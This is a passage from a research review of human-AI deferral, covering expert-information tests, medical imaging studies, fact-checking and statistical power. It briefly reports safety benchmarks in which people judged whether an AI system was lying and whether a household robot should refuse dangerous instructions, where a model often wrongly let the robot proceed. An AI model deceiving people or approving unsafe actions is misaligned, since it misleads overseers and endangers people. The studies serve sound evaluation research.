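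The choice of X is also a problem, because the researchers matched students on the semester and on facts recorded at enrolment, such as school grades. An adviser who reacted to last term's university grades could also have produced a significant result, even though an algorithm could easily have used those grades. The corrected p-values were between 0.040 and 0.050, so the evidence is much weaker than in the bleeding study. The advisers' notes mention money troubles and personal circumstances, which supports the idea that advisers used private information. One adviser found classes in nearby buildings for a student who couldn't walk far. But 67% is not an estimate of how often advisers used such information.

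Anyone testing a predictive model can avoid the problem by asking the expert for a forecast that nobody acts on, or by choosing an outcome that the expert's decision can't change, such as whether a disease is already present.

### Matching on the inputs or on the model's answer

The null hypothesis Y ⊥ H | X concerns every algorithm that could use the inputs X. Efficiency concerns one particular model. Alur and colleagues note that researchers can match cases on the model's answer instead of its inputs, which changes the null hypothesis to

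Y ⊥ H | f(X)

If matching on the inputs gives a positive result for a yes-or-no outcome, and the expert's decisions did not influence that outcome, then no model of those inputs is efficient relative to someone who sees both the inputs and the expert's answer. Such a model must give the same prediction whenever the inputs are the same, even though the true probability varies with the expert's answer.

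A negative result is much less reassuring about a given model. Suppose a model receives each patient's age but ignores it and forecasts a 30% risk of a bad outcome for everyone. The true risk is 20% for young patients and 40% for old ones, and the two groups are equally large. A doctor who knows nothing but age calls the old patients high-risk. Matching patients on the inputs pairs old with old and young with young, so her answers are the same within each pair and swapping them changes nothing. Yet she can easily exploit the model's errors. Raising the forecasts for old patients by ten percentage points and lowering those for young patients by ten would reduce the mean squared error by 0.01. Matching on the model's forecast would reveal this, because it pairs old patients with young ones.

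But a model can be exploitable even if the expert adds nothing to its answer. Suppose it forecasts 30% for everyone when everyone's true risk is 40%, and the doctor's opinions are unrelated to the outcomes. Neither way of matching would give a positive result, but someone who had only counted past outcomes could add ten percentage points to each forecast and reduce the mean squared error by 0.01.

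Both kinds of error appear in the formula for the largest possible gain. If V consists of the model's answer and the expert's answer, then

E[m(V)²] = E[(E[Y | f(X)] − f(X))²] + E[(E[Y | f(X), H] − E[Y | f(X)])²]

The first term on the right is the model's calibration error. The second measures how much the expected outcome changes once the expert's answer is known. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is zero exactly when Y ⊥ H | f(X). A model is therefore efficient relative to someone who has only the model's and the expert's answers if and only if it is calibrated and the expert's answer adds nothing to it.

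When outcomes are numbers, independence is a stricter condition than efficiency. A doctor's answer can be related to the outcome because it predicts the size of the model's error, even if not its direction.

In the bleeding study, matching on the score gave nearly the same result as matching on the nine inputs, with 36 pairs against 3. The score is a whole number rather than a risk, so before checking calibration, researchers would have to assign each score the rate of adverse outcomes among past patients who had it. As with the other tests, the cases must also be new to the model.

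### Groups that a class of algorithms can't separate

Matching patients on the inputs supports strong conclusions, but the groups quickly become small. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by their nine rounded inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a few patients. Groups this small can show that doctors add something on average, but can hardly show for which patients. Matching on the score gives large groups, in which doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes for scores from 6 to 11 and for scores just above and below 2. However, this result applies only to the particular scoring system used.

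A compromise is to form groups that no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully divide. In their 2024 work on the method, Alur and colleagues call a set of cases S indistinguishable if

|Cov(c(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every algorithm c in the class, where α is a small tolerance. The members of S may have quite different inputs, but no algorithm in the class has answers that track the outcome among them. The idea is closely related to multicalibration. If the expert's answers do track the outcome inside S, the expert is using something that the class misses, which could be side information or a pattern in X too complicated for those algorithms.

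The method for combining the two is simple. Researchers divide all cases into indistinguishable sets and, within each set, fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's answer. For a new case, they find its set and apply that set's line. Alur and colleagues prove that the result can be compared with every algorithm in the class at once. If outcomes and answers lie between 0 and 1, and a + bH is the fitted line, then within S

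E[(Y − a − bH)²] ≤ E[(Y − c(X))²] − 4 Cov(H, Y)² + 2α

The proof has two steps. First, the algorithms' answers are nearly unrelated to the outcome inside S, so none of them can improve on the squared error of the average of Y by more than 2α. Second, fitting a line to the expert's answers reduces the squared error of that average by Cov(H, Y)²/Var(H). Because H lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(H, Y)². With a covariance of 0.05, for example, the fitted line's squared error is lower than any of the algorithms' by at least 0.01 − 2α. The theorem assumes that researchers know the true averages and have sets that really are indistinguishable.

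For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used the class of decision trees with at most three levels of yes-or-no splits, and gave the trees the score as well as its nine inputs. This produced seven groups, within which doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes. On 724 held-out patients, predicting each group's average gave a mean squared error of 0.144 (95% interval 0.128 to 0.161), and using the doctors' decisions as well reduced it to 0.136 (0.121 to 0.154). The researchers did not find this improvement significant. However, comparing separate intervals can miss a real improvement here, because both errors come from the same patients and rise and fall together. Even so, the doctors' decisions reduced the error by only about 5%, which is striking because their extra knowledge is beyond reasonable doubt.

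The seven groups also offer a simple way to divide decisions between doctors and automatic rules. For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the choice to the doctor, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Under one policy, doctors decide only in the group where their judgement seems to add most, and 86% of decisions are automatic. This policy admits 97.4% of the patients who go on to do badly. It also admits 53.6% of the patients who don't, compared with 77.0% when doctors decide every case. The policy would be hard to defend in practice because guidelines call for catching at least 99% of the patients who do badly. Its results may also look too favourable, because the researchers compared all the policies on the same 724 patients.

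### Eight algorithms and three radiologists

A study of chest X-rays by Alur and colleagues shows how an expert can have real information and still be almost useless to a deferral rule. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The study compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 new images, using other radiologists' labels as the ground truth. The algorithms came from the leaderboard of a public competition and had been trained on 224,316 images. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

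The researchers then grouped the images by the algorithms' answers. All eight algorithms gave a positive answer on 148 images, so their answers can't distinguish the positive cases in this group from the negative ones. The radiologists could do so to some extent. They correctly identified 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the positive cases, and 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the negative ones.

These rates imply that the group contains 106 positive and 42 negative cases, which is enough to calculate how useful each radiologist's answers are. In the table, "best use" means giving the answer that was more often right after each of the radiologist's replies. The last column gives the mean squared error of a forecast that uses the actual frequencies.

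| Source of answers | Positives right | Negatives right | Total right | Total right with best use | Squared error with best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 0.203 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 | 107 | 0.187 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 | 106 | 0.196 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 | 107 | 0.196 |

Deferring to a radiologist on this group gains at most one case out of 148, and deferring to the second radiologist loses nine. But Alur and colleagues conclude that radiologists outperform all eight algorithms here. They measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes-or-no answers and outcomes. Anything that gives the same answer to every case in the group scores zero, so a radiologist only has to do better than chance to outperform it. The radiologists' calculated coefficients are about 0.28, 0.19 and 0.19.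 These are good evidence that their answers contain information, but a system that adopted those answers would hardly benefit.

The forecasts benefit more. After a positive reply from the first radiologist, 79% of cases are truly positive, and after a negative reply 49% are. Forecasting these rates instead of a flat 72% reduces the squared error by 0.016, or 8%. The theorem's lower bound on this reduction is 0.012. These reductions are slightly optimistic because the rates come from the same 148 images used to measure the error.

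The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so whatever they noticed was in the image. The comparison treats each algorithm's answer as a yes or no. Classifiers like these normally compute a probability first, and the probabilities might have separated some of the 148 images without a radiologist's help. For two of the four other conditions in the study, fluid around the lungs and consolidation, at least two radiologists again had higher coefficients than the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. The results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs looked similar but were too uncertain to count.

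### Guessing who escaped

Alur and colleagues also studied a task with no experts. In an escape-room game, a group of people solve puzzles to get out of a locked room. Volunteers looked at photographs of groups after the game and guessed whether they had succeeded. Some volunteers had no training, and others first saw 4, 8 or 12 photographs with the answers. Five algorithms made the same prediction from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling. The best algorithms did at least as well as the volunteers overall. But on the 189 photographs where all five algorithms predicted success, the volunteers could pick out some of the groups that had failed.

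Since a better algorithm might have made the volunteers unnecessary, the researchers built a stronger model by combining many decision trees, each up to five levels deep. It classified 72.2% of the photographs correctly, compared with 67.3% for the best set of volunteers. The researchers then grouped the 860 photographs by the model's forecast, and the volunteers' guesses were still correlated with the outcome in every group. It's plausible that the volunteers had side information, because people who see a whole photograph can notice things that the 33 features leave out.

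The model was also badly calibrated. Its forecasts were all at most 10% or at least 90%, so a calibrated model would have been right at least 90% of the time, but this one was right only 72% of the time. Much of its error was therefore exploitable without looking at a photograph, by moving the forecasts toward 50%. Its overconfidence on new photographs also weakens the claim about trees, because the model may have left patterns there that another shallow tree could find.

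### Putting a size on the information

A p-value shows how surprising the expert's answers would be if they added nothing, but not how much they add. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define a measure that does. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each outcome follows each combination of signals and always picks the decision with the best expected payoff. Let R(Z) be that decision-maker's average payoff after seeing the signals Z. The agent-complementary information value of the expert's answers, given the model's, is

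R(f(X), H) − R(f(X))

Swapping the roles of H and f(X) gives the value of the model to the expert. In an experiment with online volunteers, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more when the model helping them scored higher on this measure.

If the payoff is negative squared error, the measure equals the second term in the formula for E[m(V)²], which is the part of the gain that comes from the expert. It leaves out calibration error because the ideal decision-maker corrects the model's forecasts in both cases. A badly calibrated model can therefore score zero and still be exploitable.

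The value of a radiologist's judgement depends on the payoff. If every right answer in the group of 148 X-rays earns one point, the first and third radiologists each add 1/148 of a point per case, and the second adds nothing. Suppose instead that a false alarm loses two points and a missed case loses one. The algorithms give a positive answer for everyone, so they lose 2 × 42 = 84 points. The second radiologist loses 2 × 22 = 44 points for false alarms and 29 for missed cases, a total of 73. The first loses 65 and the third loses 75, so even plain deferral to any of the three would beat the algorithms. When people can't agree on the right penalties, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

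To estimate the measure, researchers fit one model that predicts the outcome from f(X) alone and another that uses f(X) and H, choose the best decision under each, and compare the average payoffs. This reintroduces the training problems that ExpertTest avoids. Guo and colleagues advise testing both models on cases they weren't fitted to and checking their calibration, since the calculation treats their forecasts as true probabilities. A method that fits poorly can miss information that is present, so they also compare results from linear regression, boosted trees and neural networks.

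## What deferral studies with real experts have found

Most research on deferral uses simulated experts, because few datasets record what people answered on each case. In one common simulation, which Mozannar and colleagues also use, the expert recognises some kinds of image perfectly and guesses at random on the rest. This is a fair way to check whether an algorithm can find a known advantage. But because the researchers chose where the expert is good, the result can't show whether real people are better than a real model on any recognisable kind of case.

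### Early results

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues also tested deferral on five datasets that included real people's answers. People had named the objects in photographs, some distorted by noise, judged whether online posts contained hate speech, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays. The table shows how often three deferral systems were right on held-out cases. The first defers whenever the model's confidence falls below a single cut-off. The second compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the person's chance of being right. Both use an ordinary model, whereas the third, RealizableSurrogate, trains the model and the deferral rule together.

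| Task | Single cut-off | Two estimates | RealizableSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Photographs with the least noise | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Photographs with the most noise | 75.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Reoffending | 67.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| X-rays: air around the lung | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| X-rays: cloudy areas in the lung | 89.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

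Estimating where the people were strong made little difference. The system that did this beat the single cut-off by at most 0.6 points and did slightly worse on four of the seven tasks. The reoffending dataset left only about 200 cases for each test, which is too few to tell the systems apart.

Mozannar and colleagues report that the combined system often did better than either the person or the model alone. They plotted the separate accuracies but did not tabulate them, so the exact gains and deferral rates are hard to determine. On two further X-ray conditions, no system beat the radiologists, and RealizableSurrogate deferred the cases to them. This result is disappointing for anyone building a human-AI team, but it may still be a success as a test of the model, because a rule that always defers would beat the model alone if the radiologists were more accurate than the model.

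Some of these people also had an advantage, because they had helped to decide which answers counted as right. For hate speech and the X-rays, the researchers took the consensus of several annotators as the right answer and picked one of those annotators at random to play the expert. If three people who know nothing answer by tossing coins and the majority counts as correct, each of them will be right three quarters of the time.

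### Clinicians and imaging models

In the same year, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a medical deferral system, in *Nature Medicine*. CoDoC leaves an existing imaging model unchanged and uses only its confidence score. From past cases, it learns at which scores clinicians are more reliable than the model. In British breast cancer screening, two readers examine each scan and disagreements go to arbitration. Compared with that process, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms at the same rate of missed cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The tuberculosis results are more relevant to exploitable error because they compare CoDoC with the model as well as with clinicians. At the same rate of missed cases, CoDoC produced 5–15% fewer false alarms than either, but only for three of five commercial models.

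A newer study of chest X-rays, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), found that deferring to radiologists was no more accurate than using the model alone. It used 324 images for which both radiologists and a model had judged whether each of 14 conditions was present. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into one set. The model was right 92.0% of the time, the pooled radiologists 91.9%, and the best deferral system 92.0%.

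This null result looks more like a failure of training than a lack of exploitable error. The model beat the radiologists on several conditions, with the largest leads for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and fractures. Since the two were almost level overall, the radiologists must have been ahead on other conditions by nearly as much in total. If the model led by 7 points on each of three conditions, the radiologists' leads on the other eleven would add up to about 20 points, and sending them those eleven would raise average accuracy across all fourteen by 20/14, or 1.4 points. Some of these leads may be chance in a dataset this small. But even a rule based only on the condition should have found some gain, and Sun and colleagues suspect that their rule overfitted.

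When the rule could also choose a radiologist who had seen the model's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a person. That is 14 more correct answers per 100 deferred cases. The gain is surprisingly large, because radiologists with the model's help were right only 92.3% of the time overall, and a rule that used only the condition did just as well. The result needs repeating on other data. Because these radiologists had already seen the model's advice, it also gives little evidence of what they could have corrected unaided.

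The same researchers report that plain deferral succeeded on two larger sets of X-rays, but these tests paired real radiologists with a simulated model. They created the model's answers by flipping correct labels at a different rate for each condition. On one set, the model was right 91.0% of the time, the radiologists 90.2% and the deferral system 95.0%. Because the model's error rate was designed to vary by condition, a deferral rule could easily learn when to defer, so these results have the same weakness as those with simulated experts.

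*DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical scans, choosing for each pixel whether to use a model or clinicians' annotations. It leaves most pixels to the model, and deferring on the rest improves the outlines. But clinicians can't usefully judge one pixel at a time, so a hospital would have to ask them to annotate a larger area than the system needs.

### A success in fact-checking

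The clearest recent gain comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and judges whether a sentence written by a Gemini model is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict to measure confidence. They also asked 475 people from the recruitment site Prolific to check the sentences with their own online research. The participants had passed a filter for general competence but were not professional fact-checkers.

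The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. The majority vote of the people who checked each sentence, about five or six on average, was right on 80.6%. The researchers then gave people the final say on the 280 sentences (15%) where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so deferring to people added about 30 right answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

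The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain is probably a little too high. But a range of cut-offs gave an improvement, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. A more serious limit is that the human answer was a majority vote. A single person was right 75.1% of the time, 5.5 points less than the majority. If the same gap held on the 280 deferred sentences, a single person would be right on about 66% of them, and the gain would be roughly half as large.

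### Much smaller gains on other questions

Two later studies, both led by Rishub Jain, tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks and gained much less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people from Prolific on science questions, puzzles, long documents, factual research and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of up to three people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the model's answer and the human vote by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more right answers than the model alone.

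Deferral failed here because people did even worse than GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. The model was right on 37.7% of them and people on only 28.4%, whereas in the fact-checking study people did much better than the model on such cases. GPT-5-mini's confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which questions people might help with. But these people were not experts. On a set of graduate-level science questions, their majority vote was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the model, and we can't infer from this whether a chemist could correct the model on chemistry.

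Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and models were closer in performance. The tasks included judging whether an AI system was lying, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was used as the human answer. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 3,163 questions that they had not used to fit their deferral rules.

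| Task and model | Model alone | People alone | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Mixed questions, GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Safety questions, Sonnet 4.6 | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| Safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% |

The safety figures in the table are for a rule that defers when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. With Sonnet, the rule sent about 10% of questions to people. With Gemini, it sent only 54 of the 3,163. Neither improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero. A second method, which compares the model's confidence with the level of agreement among the people, did slightly better. It gained 0.9 points with either model, and both gains were statistically significant. But it needs people to answer every question before it can choose, so it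 isn't deferral in the strict sense.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless see a large opportunity, because people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right 78% of the time. That figure exaggerates how much of the error is exploitable. On yes-or-no questions, a person tossing a coin would also be right on about half of the model's mistakes, and nobody could tell in advance which half.

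### Advantages the rules missed

Some of the people's advantages over the models followed a clear pattern, but the deferral rules failed to use them. In one dataset, CulturalBench, the task is to mark which of four proposed answers to a question about a culture are true. Exactly one is true in 93% of the 1,227 questions, but the models often marked several.

When Gemini marked more than one answer as true, people were right and Gemini wrong on 187 questions, while the reverse happened on 37. When it marked exactly one, Gemini was right and people wrong on 117 questions, while the reverse happened on 12. Deferring to people whenever Gemini marked more than one answer would therefore have added 150 right answers, a gain of 12 points, compared with 3 for the best rule that Shi and colleagues tested. For Sonnet, deferring whenever it marked more than one answer would have gained 6 points instead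 of 1.5.

The researchers noticed this pattern in the same questions that supply these figures, so a fair test would need new ones. They had also kept CulturalBench out of the training data, so their rules could not have learned the pattern. But a split of 187 to 37 is much too lopsided to be luck. Exploiting the pattern may not require any human knowledge of culture, since anyone who knew that nearly every question has one true answer could have told the model to pick its best candidate.

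The household robot tasks are a better example of people noticing something the model missed. People were right on 84.7% of the tasks and Sonnet on 78.3%, so deferring to people every time would have gained 6.4 points, while the best deferral rule gained 1.0. Sonnet mostly erred by letting the robot proceed when it should have refused. On one group of tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they still did much better on this group.

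Confidence was a poor guide here. The researchers measured Sonnet's confidence by asking it each question five times and checking how often it gave the same answer. On many unsafe tasks it gave the same wrong answer all five times, which counted as full confidence. When the people were unanimous too, the rule that compared confidence kept the model's answer, and this lost 39 corrections. The best rule gained 5.4 points on these tasks when it used individual people instead of a vote of three, so the advantage doesn't depend on pooling. However, only 11 people supplied the answers, and another 11 might do worse.

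Shi and colleagues also gave a language model written advice on which questions suit people, based on patterns in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. For example, the advice was to trust people with web searches, social manipulation and cultural judgement. On average, this did no better than the model alone, gaining about 5 points on the lie-detection questions but losing about 7 on the cultural ones. People who rely on a general sense of what AI is bad at may have the same trouble on a new task.

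### Combining answers instead of choosing between them

A system can also combine a person's answer with the model's. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups annotators who make similar errors, such as mistaking horses for deer. For each group, it trains a model that takes both the case and the person's label as inputs. The system assigns a new person to a group based on a few examples they label. It accepts only people who are less accurate than its base model.

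On image and text tasks with a mix of real and simulated annotators, this approach outperformed both leading deferral methods and the annotators. That supports the idea that a less accurate person's answer can still be useful evidence. But the annotators were less accurate than the base model, so outperforming them doesn't show that the approach improves on the model alone.

Forecasts of world events are well suited to merging because they are probabilities. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a language model system that read news articles and answered questions from online forecasting platforms. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the platforms' crowds. A weighted average of the two did slightly better than the crowd alone. In 2025, the investment firm Bridgewater reported a similar result for its AIA Forecaster. The system was less accurate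 than the prices on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

In both cases the model's errors were exploitable, since anyone could have improved on its forecasts by copying the crowd or the market. More surprisingly, the AI's forecasts still added useful information, even though they were less accurate. These results don't show what one person could do, because a crowd forecast or a market price pools the knowledge of many forecasters, most of whom would probably do worse alone.

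### Whether stronger models leave less to gain

A deferral system can't raise accuracy by more than the model's error rate, so gains must eventually shrink as models improve. Xu and colleagues left out one set of factual questions because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly, so even perfect helpers could have added only 1.7 points. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, and rejected several tests of AI monitoring because models had almost mastered them. The published gains therefore come from tasks that researchers picked because models still did badly, and gains on a typical task may be smaller.

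Below that ceiling, comparisons between studies show no clear pattern. Jain and colleagues' system was the most accurate of the language systems, yet deferral removed 13% of its errors, compared with about 1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2% of Sonnet's. The tasks, people and confidence measures all differed, and any of these differences could matter more than the model's strength.

The study by Shi and colleagues allows a better comparison because it paired several models with the same people and nearly the same questions. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, was right about 53% of the time. A trained rule raised this by 12 points, to 65%, but it sent 96% of the questions to people. Sending every question to people would have raised accuracy almost as much. For Gemini and Sonnet, which were about as accurate as the people, the best gain was 0.9 points.

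The weaker of Gemini and Sonnet also gained more on seven of the eight datasets, taking the best of the three rules for each model. On factual research questions, the best rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, but Gemini's only from 89.2% to 89.6%. On CulturalBench, Gemini was the weaker model and gained more. Several of the differences across the eight datasets are smaller than a percentage point, though, and a model that is unlucky on a set of questions will look both weaker and easier to correct.

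Gains from deferral probably shrink once a model outperforms the people checking it, but the evidence comes from one group of crowd workers and a handful of models, all since replaced by newer ones. To measure how quickly the gain falls, researchers would need to test a series of models on the same cases with the same specialists.

### Whether people need extra information

People sometimes beat a model without any side information. The household robot tasks are the best evidence, because the instructions prohibited outside help and people worked from the same task descriptions as the models. In fact-checking, both the AI and the people could search the web, although they may have found different pages. In these cases, people probably judged some questions better by drawing on their experience of kitchens or of unreliable websites.

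Studies of medical images offer weaker support. In the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, the radiologists were as accurate as the model, and deferral brought no improvement. The radiologists studied by Alur and colleagues saw things in X-rays that the algorithms missed, but deferral could have made little use of them. CoDoC did better, but readers in a screening programme can often consult earlier scans, so its gains might come from extra information, skill at reading the image, or both.

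None of these studies varied what people could see while keeping the people, the cases and the model the same. A hospital could do this by asking doctors to judge each case from the model's inputs alone, and then again after meeting the patient. If deferral improved results only with the second set of judgments, the doctors' advantage would come from what they learned from meeting the patient.

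## What a failure to beat the model shows

When a deferral rule or a residual model brings no gain, the model may be efficient relative to the person. This conclusion follows if the test would have shown a gain had the person been able to predict the direction of the model's errors.

The logic is sound, and the "if" premise would hold for an ideal test. The largest gain that V permits, E[m(V)²], is zero only if the model is efficient. A test would therefore show whether the model is efficient if it covered everything the person could see, searched every possible correction, measured squared error and had unlimited cases. Real tests fall short in several ways, any of which can produce a null result for an exploitable model.

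A finding of "no gain" usually means that the measured gain wasn't statistically significant, and in a small test a real gain of several points can easily fail to reach significance.

### Other explanations for a null result

| Explanation | Why the test finds no gain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Information hidden from the deferral rule | The rule uses only X, so it can't pick out the cases where the person knows more | Use the person's answer as an input, or run ExpertTest |
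| Failed training | The algorithm settles on a poor rule | Plant a known error and see whether the test finds it |
| Too few cases | Chance variation is larger than the gain | Calculate the smallest gain the test could reliably detect |
| Unrecorded cues | Nothing in the records reflects what the person noticed | Have the person write down cues and a forecast before the outcome |
| Too narrow a class of rules | No rule in the class fits the pattern | Repeat the test with more flexible rules |
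| A loss that hides small improvements | Better forecasts leave the yes-or-no answers unchanged | Measure the squared error of probabilities |
| Rare cases lost in an average | Large errors on a few cases barely change the total | Pay people to search for such cases, and test them separately |

Several of these can apply at once. In the 100-case example, even a system that used the person's answers could not have used their confidence if the answers had been recorded only as yes or no.

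The choice of loss matters even when everything relevant is on record. In the bleeding example, the ideal correction raises the forecast to 50% for patients on blood thinners and lowers it to 25% for the rest. But if the hospital treats only forecasts above 50% as a yes, no patient's answer changes, so a test that counts right answers would not detect the improvement. Alur and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, noting that ExpertTest could never detect expertise if the loss took the same value on every dataset.

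Researchers can check the training directly by planting an error. For example, they could lower the model's forecasts by ten points for every patient over 70 with a fast pulse, then run the whole procedure again. If the residual model doesn't find the planted error, its failure to find a natural error of the same size is only weak evidence that none exists.

### How many cases a test needs

The combined system and the model alone answer the same cases, so only the cases where exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. Let p be the share of such cases and δ the system's true gain in accuracy over the model. On each case, the system's score minus the model's is 1, 0 or −1. This difference has mean δ and variance p − δ², so the gain measured over n cases has a standard error of √((p − δ²)/n).

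For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a gain is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × (p − δ²) / δ²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this formula to language model leaderboards. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) traces the formula to Miettinen (1968) and Connor (1987).

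Suppose the system is right and the model wrong on 5.5% of cases, and the reverse is true on 4.5%. The true gain is then 1 point, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 7,800 cases. With n cases, the smallest gain a test can detect with the same power is roughly 2.80 × √(p/n), where p is the share of cases on which only one of the two is right (here 10%). With 500 cases that is 4 points, and a true gain of 1 point would reach significance only about one time in ten.

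Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulated a 2-point gain with the same 10% disagreement. The test detected the gain about a quarter of the time with 500 cases and nearly 80% of the time with 2,000. Small tests also mislead when they do detect a gain, because the significant results with 500 cases exaggerated it by a factor of 1.9 on average.

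A test can still detect gains below the 80% mark, the size it has an 80% chance of detecting. Such gains are more often missed than found only if they are below about 70% of the mark, though *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes all of them that way. With 500 cases, a gain of 2.8 points has an even chance of reaching significance.

A rule that rarely changes the model's answer is easier to test because the results vary less by chance. If the system and the model differ on only 2% of cases, about 1,600 cases are enough to detect a 1-point gain. With language models, some of the variation comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the formula that shows how much sampling several answers per question can reduce the smallest detectable gain.

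Researchers should do this calculation before they see the results. Kotawala warns against computing a test's power afterwards from the gain it measured, as do Card and colleagues. A measured gain near zero always implies low power, however large the test, so computing power this way adds nothing. Kotawala also found that standard calculators can mislead, because most assume that the two systems answered different questions. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the right number of cases is 1,028. Three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala checked lead to 515 if the user makes the obvious adjustment for the correlation.

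The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. In the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, where deferral brought no gain, the model and the radiologists judged 14 conditions on each of 324 images. If the deferral system and the model differed on 10% of those 4,536 judgements, the smallest reliably detectable gain was 1.3 points if the judgements were independent, and 4.9 points if the 14 judgements on each image carried no more information than one. A rule based only on the condition might have gained about 1.4 points, so the test could easily have missed it.

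For residual models, the same formula applies with p − δ² replaced by the variance across cases of the change in squared error. In the bleeding example, about 760 fresh patients would be enough to detect the gain of 0.010 from knowing who takes blood thinners. If the hospital recorded only whether doctors admitted each patient, the largest possible gain would fall to 0.001, and detecting it would take about 6,400 patients. Both figures assume that the residual model has already learned the ideal correction, which takes further patients. Halving the size of a bias quadruples the number of patients needed.

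### The limits-to-learning gap

A residual model with many features may bring no gain because the harm from fitting noise cancels out what it has learned. Economists have the same problem when they try to predict share prices from decades of data and thousands of candidate patterns. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) propose a correction in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*. They reason that an overfitted model should do worse than no prediction at all when its target is pure noise, so an overfitted model that does just as well as no prediction has found some signal.

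Their method applies when each prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data, with weights that depend only on the features. Ordinary regression works this way. Suppose first that the outcomes are pure noise with variance σ². The prediction for a new case is then a weighted sum of old noise, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Let L be the average of that sum over the test cases. Old noise is unrelated to new noise, so the two variances add up and the mean squared error is

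σ² + σ²L = σ²(1 + L)

Predicting zero every time would give an error of σ². L, the limits-to-learning gap, is the proportion by which overfitting inflates the error. Researchers can calculate L from the features without using the outcomes.

If there is also a real pattern, the predictor will miss part of it, which adds to its error. In large samples the error is therefore at least σ²(1 + L). Let R² be the share of the mean squared outcome that the predictor removes on new cases, and R*² the share that someone who knew the true pattern would remove. Rearranging gives

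R*² ≥ (R² + L) / (1 + L)

If the gap is 0.25 and R² is 0, true predictability is at least 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. Pure noise would give an R² of about −0.25 and a bound of zero. A gap of this size is not unusual. An ordinary regression with 20 unrelated features fitted to 100 patients has a gap of about 0.25.

The same algebra applies to residual models. The outcome becomes the residual, and predicting zero means leaving the model's answer alone. R² is then the gain divided by the model's mean squared error, and R*² is E[m(V)²] divided by the same quantity. If a residual model has an R² of zero and a gap of 0.25, the bound implies that an ideal correction would remove at least a fifth of the model's squared error, although an ordinary test would count the result as null.

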